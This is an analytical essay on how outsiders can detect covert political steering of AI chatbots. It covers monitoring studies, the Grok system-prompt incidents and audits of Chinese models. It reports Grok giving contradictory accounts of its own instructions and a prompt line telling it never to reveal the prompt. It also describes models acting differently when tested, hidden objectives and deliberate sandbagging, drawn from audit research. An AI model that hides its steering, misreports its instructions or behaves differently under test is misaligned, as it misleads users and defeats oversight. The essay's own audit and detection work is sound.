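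The MIT-led study by Cen and colleagues is the best example so far of monitoring on this scale. They wrote 573 questions about the 2024 US presidential election and asked each in 22 forms, such as one that began "I am a Democrat". From 23 July to 12 November 2024, they sent most of these questions daily to 12 systems, including three existing models they had connected to Google Search. They collected about 16 million answers in total (Kulp 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

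There were too many answers to read, so the team used software to turn each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They used cosine distance to measure how far each day's answer was from the average answer to that question over the whole period. Cosine distance is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The charts show sudden, lasting shifts on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The researchers could explain only the October shift, which appeared in GPT-4o when OpenAI switched the general name "gpt-4o" from the model's May version to its August version.

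The September shifts show why a visible change can be hard to interpret. On 3 September, answers from several Claude and GPT models shifted on questions about predictions and exit polls, but hardly at all on questions about the election process. It would be an odd coincidence for two rival companies to update their models on the same day, especially as the team had requested fixed versions of at least two Claude models. The study's Perplexity model also changed that day, so a change in the researchers' own software is worth ruling out.

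The shift was also very mild. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began replies to questions about vote shares by saying that accurate prediction wasn't possible. Afterwards it tended to apologise first and then say much the same. Adding an apology changes the cosine distance, but cosine distance doesn't measure whether an answer has become more favourable to a candidate, so somebody still has to read examples from before and after each shift.

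The study could also miss changes because, to save money, the team cut off each answer after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Many answers from the systems with internet access were cut off before they reached the main point, which made them look more alike than they were. The team believes this is why one version of Claude appeared not to change when its offline counterpart did.

The team tested the models through APIs because chatbot websites limited the number of questions and personalised their answers. The study therefore can't show what voters saw in ChatGPT. The project cost about $45,000, including $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Kulp that studies like this should become a staple of every US election. The cost is low enough to justify that, but future studies should preferably test the chatbots themselves.

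### Testing answers against the published norm

A compliance test compares answers with the developer's own rules, so it works without a record of earlier answers. OpenAI's test for its Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe published in March 2026, has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. The model answers each prompt once. GPT-5 Thinking then scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

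The test can show broad progress, but it would detect steering poorly. It has fewer than three prompts per clause, so a model that completely stopped following one clause would lose less than half a percentage point overall. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, but the margin of error on that three-point gap is about four points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that the test gives a low-resolution view and contains no trick questions.

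OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a more focused test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of the question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 Thinking again graded the answers, this time for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Comparing answers to mirrored prompts can show whether a model treats the two sides unequally at one point in time.

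OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1% of answers were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. An owner who slanted every answer about one Senate race might change only one answer in a million, which would hardly affect the total. OpenAI also left out answers that depend on web search, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they don't have the conversations.

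*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an outside test of whether AI models follow developers' published rules. The researchers used a language model to write 2,360 prompts from rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and collected answers from 16 models by six developers. In the main comparison, each company's own model judged whether the company's answers followed its rules. Anthropic averaged 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Google's score deserves the least weight, because the rules came from a 2022 research project, Sparrow, and Chan says it is unclear whether they still apply to Google's models.

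One of OpenAI's rules required models to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the automated judges marked them as non-compliant. Anyone using these scores to accuse a developer should read the failed answers first. Ahmed and colleagues also used only 20 prompts per rule, so a rise in violations from 5% to 8% would add less than one violation per rule.

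A compliance score is more useful for detecting steering when testers measure it repeatedly with the same prompts and the same judge. If the developer replaces the judge along with the model, nobody can tell which change moved the score.

### Detecting changes that nobody announced

A tester can also look for any change at all in how a model writes, political or not. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to do this from answers alone. Their test collects old and new answers to the same prompts and counts how often two answers have the same word or character in the same position. With *S* as the average similarity between pairs of answers, the distance between the old and new systems is

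*D* = *S*(old, old) + *S*(new, new) − 2*S*(old, new)

If two old answers match in 30 positions on average, two new ones also match in 30, and an old and a new one match in only 22, then *D* is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. If the system hasn't changed, *D* should be close to zero. To find out whether 16 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them into two groups at random many times, and see how often *D* is at least 16.

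With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing a model to save money. Gao and colleagues then used it, at a cost of less than a dollar per check, on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven served something different from the models Meta had released.

The test may also partly solve the rare-topic problem. The researchers retrained a small Llama model on computer code, and the test detected the change more than half the time from how the model continued Wikipedia passages. If political retraining leaves similar traces, a tester could detect it without asking about the affected topic. An output filter that blocks answers on one subject would leave no such traces in answers on other subjects.

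A test this sensitive also reacts to changes that don't matter. In *AgentProv* (2026), a system message consisting of a single space triggered it on three of five models. The paper also found that 44% of 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, didn't follow the model's official conversation format, and some of them added hidden system prompts. *AgentProv* proposes another test, based on how models use tools, that such prompts mostly don't affect. That helps a customer checking which model a service is running, but someone looking for covert steering needs to detect hidden prompts.

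A finding of no difference also has limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers of well-known models. It cautioned that passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the real model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

Newer methods make constant monitoring affordable. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two next words. Even a tiny change to the model can alter which word it chooses, so the method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) records the probability a model assigns to its next word, which some APIs reveal but chatbot websites generally don't. The study checked 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Testing every service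 every hour at the 5% level would have given about 27,000 false alarms, so the study needed a far stricter threshold.

It would make sense to run a cheap test of this kind all the time and, whenever it finds a change, put the full set of political questions to the system and pay people to grade the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which monitors services with ordinary prompts, notes that repeated full evaluations are usually too expensive across many models. Running them after a detected change would reduce cost and false alarms, though the tester should also run them occasionally in case the cheap test missed something.

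### Who moved the answers, and why?

These tests can show that answers moved, but not who moved them or why. A small *p*-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a deliberate instruction and an ordinary update can produce identical answers.

Technical clues can sometimes narrow down what changed. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed that the full set of scores a model gives to possible next words carries a signature of its final layer. If the signature stays the same while the scores change, the developer has probably kept that layer and changed something else, which could be a hidden prompt or another part of the model.

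*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tries to recognise steering directly from the answers. It provides a dataset of 15 models for studying how an auditor who can't see inside a system can judge whether its owner has given it a goal hidden from customers. A reliable method would make an accidental cause less plausible, but investigators would still have to find out who had set the goal.

With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could separate the prompt's effect from the model's by running the archived questions on all four combinations of old and new prompt and model. If, for example, the old prompt gives 5% slanted answers with either model and the new prompt gives 8% with either model, the prompt edit must have caused the rise. This test works only if the developer has kept the old model, so a commitment should include a promise to preserve retired versions for auditors.

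The edit could still have been clumsy rather than dishonest. To establish who wanted the change and what they expected it to do, investigators would need the developer's records:

- every version of the system prompt, with the date of each edit, who made it, who approved it and the reason they gave
- the exact model behind each product name on each date, and the rules for sending users to one model or another
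- changes to post-training, including new data, instructions to human raters and the kinds of answer the developer rewarded
- changes to search sources, memory features and output filters
- test results from before the release, which would show whether the developer knew the answers would move
- requests from owners, executives, customers or officials about how the system should answer

Developers won't readily give these records to outsiders. *Log Probability Tracking* reports that two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details when asked about suspected changes. *AISPA* proposes that independent auditors examine system prompts and keep them confidential, which would answer the objection that publishing a prompt helps attackers. The same arrangement could cover training records, which companies have stronger commercial reasons to protect.

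Auditors would also need to know that the records are genuine. Chan suggests hardware-signed attestation, in which a chip in the data centre signs a statement of which system prompt is running, so that outsiders can check it against the published one. He warns that this might slow the system down. Attestation also couldn't show why somebody wrote the prompt, so investigators would still depend on the approval records, related messages and the people who were there.

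## Which cases of steering have come to light, and what exposed them?

In the best-documented cases, outsiders had very few of these records, only some strange answers, sometimes the text of a system prompt, and whatever the company chose to tell them. Most of the cases involve Grok, partly because it replies to people publicly on X. Throughout 2025, xAI presented Grok as truth-seeking and politically neutral, so the public norm was much the same in each case.

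### February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI let users read its prompts. Grok 3 was about a week old, so the instruction probably hadn't been there long.

The text was strong evidence, and xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin soon confirmed it was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone, that Musk "was not involved at any point", and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He wrote in another post that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. Although outsiders could check the instruction, they couldn't verify his account of the employee.

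Babuschkin also cited the readable prompt as proof of xAI's openness. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. He replied that this line was only meant to stop Grok from accidentally including the prompt in answers.

xAI's promise of truth-seeking made the instruction harder to defend, and Babuschkin conceded that it was "obviously not in line with our values". But an order to ignore criticism of the owner would embarrass almost any company, with or without a promise. The readable prompt contributed much more to exposing it.

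A second change on the same subject caused xAI much less trouble. On 13 April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and instead said the largest source was hard to identify. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave this answer, even when the question was rephrased, and The Decoder took the consistency as a sign of deliberate modification. That is plausible, but The Decoder had no new instruction as evidence. Users got an answer more favorable to Musk, as they had in February, but this time xAI had no exposed instruction to explain.

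### May 2025: "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions from X users with comments about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary. CNBC reproduced the behaviour, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

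Users noticed within hours because the replies were absurd, bringing up South Africa in answers about baseball. They could see that something was wrong without a neutrality norm or any opinion about the country.

Grok's statements about the cause contradicted each other. When CNBC asked Grok whether it was programmed to promote the idea, the reply was no. Other users got a reply that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The second reply was closer to the truth, but outsiders couldn't have known which to believe.

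xAI confirmed the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this violated its "internal policies and core values", and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quoted its admission that the change had bypassed its existing review process. xAI didn't publicly say what had happened to whoever was responsible.

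The policies xAI cited were internal, so outsiders couldn't have used them to identify the breach. xAI could still cite them afterwards to condemn the change without saying who had wanted it or why.

In response to the scandal, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised to prevent employees from editing the prompts without review and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Two months later, the published prompts helped outsiders explain another change.

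### July 2025: the published prompt and the missing text

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, the company added instructions to the published prompt on Sunday evening. These required Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

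By Tuesday morning, users were complaining that Grok had shifted to the right. In one reply, it said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, traced the shift to the new prompt. An outsider could now compare two published texts and offer an explanation, whereas in May the public had needed xAI to explain what had changed.

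This was hardly covert steering, though, because xAI had published the instructions. Its promise to publish prompts didn't stop it from making the editorial decision, but it made public a decision that could have stayed secret, which is roughly what Carlsmith hopes for when he argues for public notice of every change.

Then, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Anyone reading the published prompt would naturally have blamed the line about politically incorrect claims added the previous Sunday. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* connected the antisemitism to the recent changes, but noted that xAI might also have altered Grok privately.

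xAI gave a different explanation late on Friday 11 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. It had run experiments to find the lines responsible. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

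Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that he searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the sentence about offending people and didn't find it. The published history therefore omitted text that xAI itself blamed for its worst failure. Someone who relied on that history could have confidently identified the wrong instruction as the cause.

The gap doesn't show that xAI hid the text deliberately. Employees were updating the repository by hand, and the old instructions may have been in a part of the system that nobody thought to copy. Willison recommended updating the repository automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. This would have closed the gap only if the copy included every instruction given to the model.

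The record has since become less useful. As of September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, xAI's new name, listed the prompt repository as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several other repositories that summer. It had probably stopped publishing changes to the prompts, since it released new versions of Grok in those ten months. The promise of May 2025 had no end date, so outsiders can ask why the repository hasn't been updated.

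### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 also came out in July, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes paying for an account and reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning trace, the text the model generates before its answer, included a search for Musk's posts on the subject. Grok then answered "Israel".

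Testers could see Musk's role only because xAI showed users the reasoning trace and searches. The answer alone would not have seemed unusual, since many people would give the same one.

They also found that Grok didn't do this consistently. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that Grok searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when a user asked for the best type of mango. In AFP's tests, most answers didn't cite Musk, but in one about the New York mayoral election, Grok said that a candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision".

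Willison checked Grok's system prompt and its search tool's description, both of which Grok readily displayed, and found no instruction from xAI to follow its owner. His best guess was that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so treated Musk's opinions as relevant when someone asked for its own. When he changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for both sides. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and then answered "Palestine".

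xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July, four days after Willison published his guess. This makes it more believable than an excuse nobody had thought of before the company needed it. It still doesn't rule out a contribution from post-training, since the prompt would look the same if xAI had rewarded answers that agreed with Musk.

xAI's stated norm probably helped more in this case than in any other Grok case. xAI wrote in the revised prompt that relying on the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". Without such a norm, the company could have argued that its chatbot may reasonably reflect its owner's opinions. Instead, it treated the behaviour as a fault and added a rule that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Outsiders could check that rule far more easily than a general promise to seek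 the truth.

### The New York Times reconstruction

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the Times measured shifts in Grok's political answers. Reporters asked Grok 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs opinion surveys. They recreated earlier versions of Grok by using its API with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates.

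By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". In June, it told an X user that violence from right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the prompt from 6 July, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

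The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that the slant came mainly from the prompt. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could confirm that the business and public versions were otherwise identical.

Forty-one questions are too few to show from the count alone that Grok had moved right in general. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, the split could be chance, since a fair coin tossed 36 times would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The movements on individual questions may well be real, because the reporters examined thousands of answers, according to WBUR (2025). The wording of the instructions, the timing of Musk's complaints and the comparison with Unprompted Grok are stronger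 evidence than the count.

A version of Grok rebuilt from the published prompts would lack the old instructions that xAI blamed for the failure on 8 July, so it couldn't show how Grok behaved during those 16 hours.

Even so, xAI's promise to publish its prompts made the reporters' work much easier, because they could partly recreate the old versions without an archive of earlier answers. xAI's neutrality claim also gave the Times's findings more force, because readers could compare the measured slant with that claim.

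The embarrassment had little lasting effect. xAI withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect after the Hitler posts, but on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that included that permission.

### November 2025: praise for the owner

In November 2025, a few days after the Grok 4.1 update, Grok began praising Elon Musk so extravagantly that X users competed to see how far it would go. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok rated him fitter than LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and morally superior to Jesus Christ. Many of the posts then disappeared.

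Musk said people had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to produce bad answers. That may explain some of the stranger comparisons, but not so easily why Grok named Musk when asked "who is the single greatest person in modern history".

The published prompts didn't explain the praise either. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reported that xAI had updated them three days earlier, and that the new text included an instruction not to base responses on beliefs stated by Musk or xAI. The private version of the chatbot said James had a significantly better physique than Musk. This difference suggests that something specific to the X version caused the praise, such as an unpublished instruction or the posts it was reading.

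Nobody outside xAI has established whether the company intended Grok to praise Musk. xAI answered Engadget's questions with a jibe about the "legacy media". If Musk had wanted flattery, he would presumably have preferred something more believable, so an accident is quite possible. The published norm against Grok adopting Musk's beliefs didn't help much, because it didn't cover praise. A rule that Grok must describe its owner as it would any other businessman would have covered the case.

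### Cases from 2026

By March 2026, xAI was openly advertising Grok's slant, so a critic who points out that Grok sounds conservative no longer exposes anything. In Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, xAI's spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" while still promising evidence-based answers. Musk boasted that it alone answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land.

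The same article describes a social media post in which someone had asked several chatbots for a yes-or-no answer on whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran. Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Claude and Gemini both replied that the question was too complicated for a yes or no. OpenAI referred Fox News to the objectivity rule in its Model Spec and to its measurements showing little political bias, but a flat "no" on such a disputed question looks like a breach of that rule. One post can't show that anybody steered ChatGPT, and the demand for a single word may have been enough to cause the answer. Still, the published rule let readers see that ChatGPT's answer needed explaining as well as Grok's.

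In July 2026, the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study of ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), Claude would make a pamphlet criticising Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The Board framed its requests as coming from a user in Australia, where foreign laws against insulting a king or a president don't apply. Overall, the models refused more often for countries that restrict such criticism.

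The Board couldn't determine the cause of this pattern. It suggested that the models might have learned biases from their training data, or that the companies might have weighed their legal risks. If a company had committed to treating requests about different governments alike, this pattern would clearly breach that commitment, but an outsider would still have to find out whether a government or a company had wanted it.

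In August, Grok's answers included false accusations against Musk and a call for assassination, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Grok attributed the answers to a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in text it reads. This explanation is weak evidence, for the same reasons as in May 2025. But Musk had no obvious motive to order these answers, so an outside attack or a malfunction is much more likely than steering by the owner.

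### Chinese models and the law behind them

China's government openly requires AI companies to restrict political content. Its 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The country's internet regulator counted 238 services that completed registration in 2024.

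A Chinese chatbot that avoids criticising the government is following its public norm. Outsiders have no promise of political neutrality to enforce, and in most cases no earlier, uncensored version to compare it with. Researchers therefore have to compare the models with foreign ones, or change the question and see whether the answer changes.

In the peer-reviewed study *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. The models dated from 2023 and 2025.

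| Model | Share of questions refused, in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| American models | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. The rate was about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them from the American models.

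Users who got these answers often could not tell that censorship might be the reason. ChatGLM's refusals included the sentence "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information", which makes a promise of objectivity sound like the reason for not answering. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. People who already knew about Liu would spot the error at once, but they had little need to ask who he was.

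Pan and Xu tested some innocent explanations for the refusals. If censored Chinese-language training data were the cause, asking in English should remove most of the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models did refuse less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. If Chinese models were just more cautious or less capable, they should also have refused more often on 30 less-sensitive political topics, but the gap with American models was much smaller there.

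These comparisons make government pressure a likely cause, but Pan and Xu state that their study can't establish a causal link. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect and refused far less often than the other models. That fits the explanation of government pressure, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference.

Other researchers have tried to isolate the political element more directly. In the preprint *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues gave models requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China, and general caution about the requested activity can't explain that difference. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) removes the political content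 from prompts and checks whether models refuse less. Both methods would also work on an American chatbot whose owner had business interests in a particular country.

Counting refusals misses deflections and omissions, however. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models prompted in Chinese tended to deflect questions rather than refuse them. They also point out that researchers can count deleted social media posts, whereas only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but many cases where sensitive material appeared in the model's reasoning and was missing from its final answer. The reasoning trace exposed these omissions, as it had exposed Grok 4's searches.

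China's law, unlike a neutrality commitment, gives outsiders a documented reason to suspect the state. The Oversight Board lacked such a reason when American models refused to criticise foreign leaders. But the law doesn't show a user which sentence the model left out.

### What the known cases leave out

Users discovered the Grok incidents because the output was ridiculous, because they could read the prompt, or because the interface displayed a search. None was discovered through a neutrality commitment alone. Discovery can also depend on luck. Grok's website once exposed the hidden prompts for its personas, including one that told the chatbot to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

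Proof came mostly from instructions people could read or from the company's own admissions, and it showed what had changed more clearly than who had wanted the change. Embarrassment didn't depend on proof. People laughed at Musk in November without knowing why Grok was praising him, while the April 2025 change, which may have been more effective as steering, attracted far less ridicule. The commitments helped mainly after people had discovered the steering, by making it harder for xAI to defend.

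Most steering may be harder to catch than these cases suggest. Suppose companies make 100 attempts to steer their chatbots, of which 20 are clumsy and 80 are careful, and outsiders catch 80% of the clumsy attempts but only 5% of the careful ones. They will know about 16 clumsy cases and 4 careful ones, so 80% of the known cases will be clumsy, though only 20% of the attempts were. These numbers are invented, but clumsy attempts will be overrepresented among known cases whenever they are much easier to catch.

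The record is also biased towards companies that allow outside scrutiny. xAI appears often partly because Musk complains about Grok in public, Grok answers in public, and xAI left its prompts readable and then published them. A developer that kept its prompts secret and gave the same slanted answers in private conversations would have far fewer known incidents. Ranking companies by that number would give xAI another reason not to keep its published prompts up to date.

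## What kinds of steering would the commitment fail to reveal?

Someone who steered an AI's answers carefully would not produce replies as absurd as Grok's about South Africa. Seven kinds of steering are especially hard to detect from outside, and each violates a premise of the detection argument.

### Seven blind spots

The commitment would not reveal shifts too small for testers to detect, because it works only if somebody notices the steering. Small shifts can still matter when a system has enough users. If 20 million voters ask a chatbot about an election and a slight slant changes one vote in 500, that is 40,000 votes, but a tester with a thousand answers from each version would probably find nothing. Small shifts can also add up across versions, so testers should compare each new version with the oldest one in their archive as well as with the previous one.

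An AI answer can be accurate and give both sides a paragraph of equal length, yet still favour one side by using its best argument and the other's third best. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids this kind of selective emphasis, but outsiders would need to know what a fair answer would have included to judge whether an answer complies. Stray's approval surveys would catch some cases, since people tend to notice when their own side's best argument is missing. The surveys would work less well on an obscure subject like bank capital rules, where most people surveyed wouldn't know the best argument.

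Outsiders may also miss steering that varies from user to user, because they can't compare answers they never see. Suppose a chatbot shifts its answers ten points to the left for half its users and ten points to the right for the others. The average shift is zero, and a tester with a new account might get a neutral answer. Testers can open accounts with different stated politics, but they can't easily imitate the months of conversation with a real user that a chatbot may remember.

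The commitment would also fail to reveal a slant that appears only in rare circumstances, because hardly anyone would ask the question that exposes it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that audits without inside access can miss a loyalty of this kind.

Steering can go undetected if an AI system behaves differently when someone tests it, because outsiders would be comparing the norm with answers that ordinary users don't get. Collecting 100,000 of these answers would only describe the test behaviour more precisely. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a model can learn during training what test questions usually look like. Typing realistic questions into the public website reduces the problem but may not remove it.

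When influence is built in during training, outsiders may be able to measure the resulting slant but not explain it. A model can keep a slant it picked up in training even if none of its instructions call for it. The premise that a breach is hard to explain innocently fails here, because most models have some slant that nobody intended.

Finally, the developer can gradually rewrite the norm. Small revisions can add up to a large change, even if the developer always complies with the current version. The argument depends on the norm staying fixed long enough for someone to breach it. A public version history preserves the evidence, but somebody has to compare the latest text with the original, not just with the last revision.

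### Would users notice?

An early experiment gives reason to doubt that users would be the best detectors of steering, even though they read far more answers than any tester could collect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions in the posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the attitudes that participants reported in a survey afterwards.

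The change in attitudes suggests that using a slanted system could make people worse at detecting the slant, because someone whose opinion has moved towards one slanted answer may find the next more reasonable. But the survey came straight after the writing task, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

People can perceive slant when asked to look for it, as the 10,000 Americans who rated 24 models did. But someone who asks a chatbot about pension reform usually wants to learn about the topic rather than check the answer for slant. Complaints from those who do notice are also hard to interpret, because some people complain about balanced answers. Suppose a million people read an answer, and 1% complain if it is balanced but 1.2% if it is slanted. The developer would see complaints rise from 10,000 to 12,000. Outsiders would see only some angry posts, which they would also see if the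 answer were balanced.

Users may be more useful once someone else has found the slant. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment run in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 people in the United States. Each person held an economic policy view that conflicted with the consensus among academic economists, and discussed it with ChatGPT over three rounds. One group first read that chatbots have biases in no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct. Two other groups first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. One of these two warnings included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

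People who thought the chatbot was biased were harder to persuade. This supports the premise that exposure hurts a steerer, who wants influence. But ChatGPT was arguing for views that most economists hold, so the warnings also made people more resistant to expert consensus. A newspaper that wrongly accuses a chatbot of bias could therefore do harm.

### What insiders can check

People with access to a model's training data and internal workings can investigate what caused its behavior as well as the behavior itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a blind audit, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Most of the teams succeeded, but a team without access to the model's internals or training data did not. In a later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors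 couldn't reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Neither exercise concerned political answers, and an auditor who found a political slant would still have to establish whether anyone had intended it.

Inside access would help with all seven blind spots, though to different degrees.

| What outsiders miss | What an insider could examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
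| Very small shifts | The developer's own tests on huge numbers of answers | The developer may not test for political slant |
| Selective emphasis | Instructions telling raters which points to reward | Raters may share a slant that nobody wrote down |
| Tailored answers | The code and stored memories that adapt answers to users | Privacy rules may put real conversations off limits |
| Rare circumstances | Training data on unusual subjects | The auditor has to know where to look |
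| Different behaviour under test | Ordinary conversations and the model's internals | Methods for reading a model's internals are immature |
| Influence from training | The recorded reason for each training decision | Someone may have recorded a false reason |
| Gradual rewriting of the norm | Drafts and messages about each revision | Lawyers may claim that some are privileged |

These records are useful only if nobody can alter them later. In a signed change log, each entry has a digital signature showing who made the change and a hash of the previous entry, so deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. But the log can't show a change that nobody recorded in it, so signatures alone wouldn't have filled the gap in xAI's published prompts.

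A company can also require several people to approve each change. Whoever made Grok's South Africa edit bypassed xAI's review process, so software should block any edit that a second person hasn't approved. Suppose each person who learns of an order to slant answers has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one person does so is 19% with two people and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, with twenty. These figures assume that people decide independently and that the owner doesn't choose the most loyal ones.

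An employee who objects to an order to slant answers also needs a safe way to report it. Whistleblower laws often protect people who report crimes or dangers to public safety, but slanting a chatbot's answers about a tax bill may be neither. A developer could use its employment contracts to protect staff who report breaches of the neutrality commitment to a named outside body, despite any confidentiality agreement.

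### The embedded evaluators

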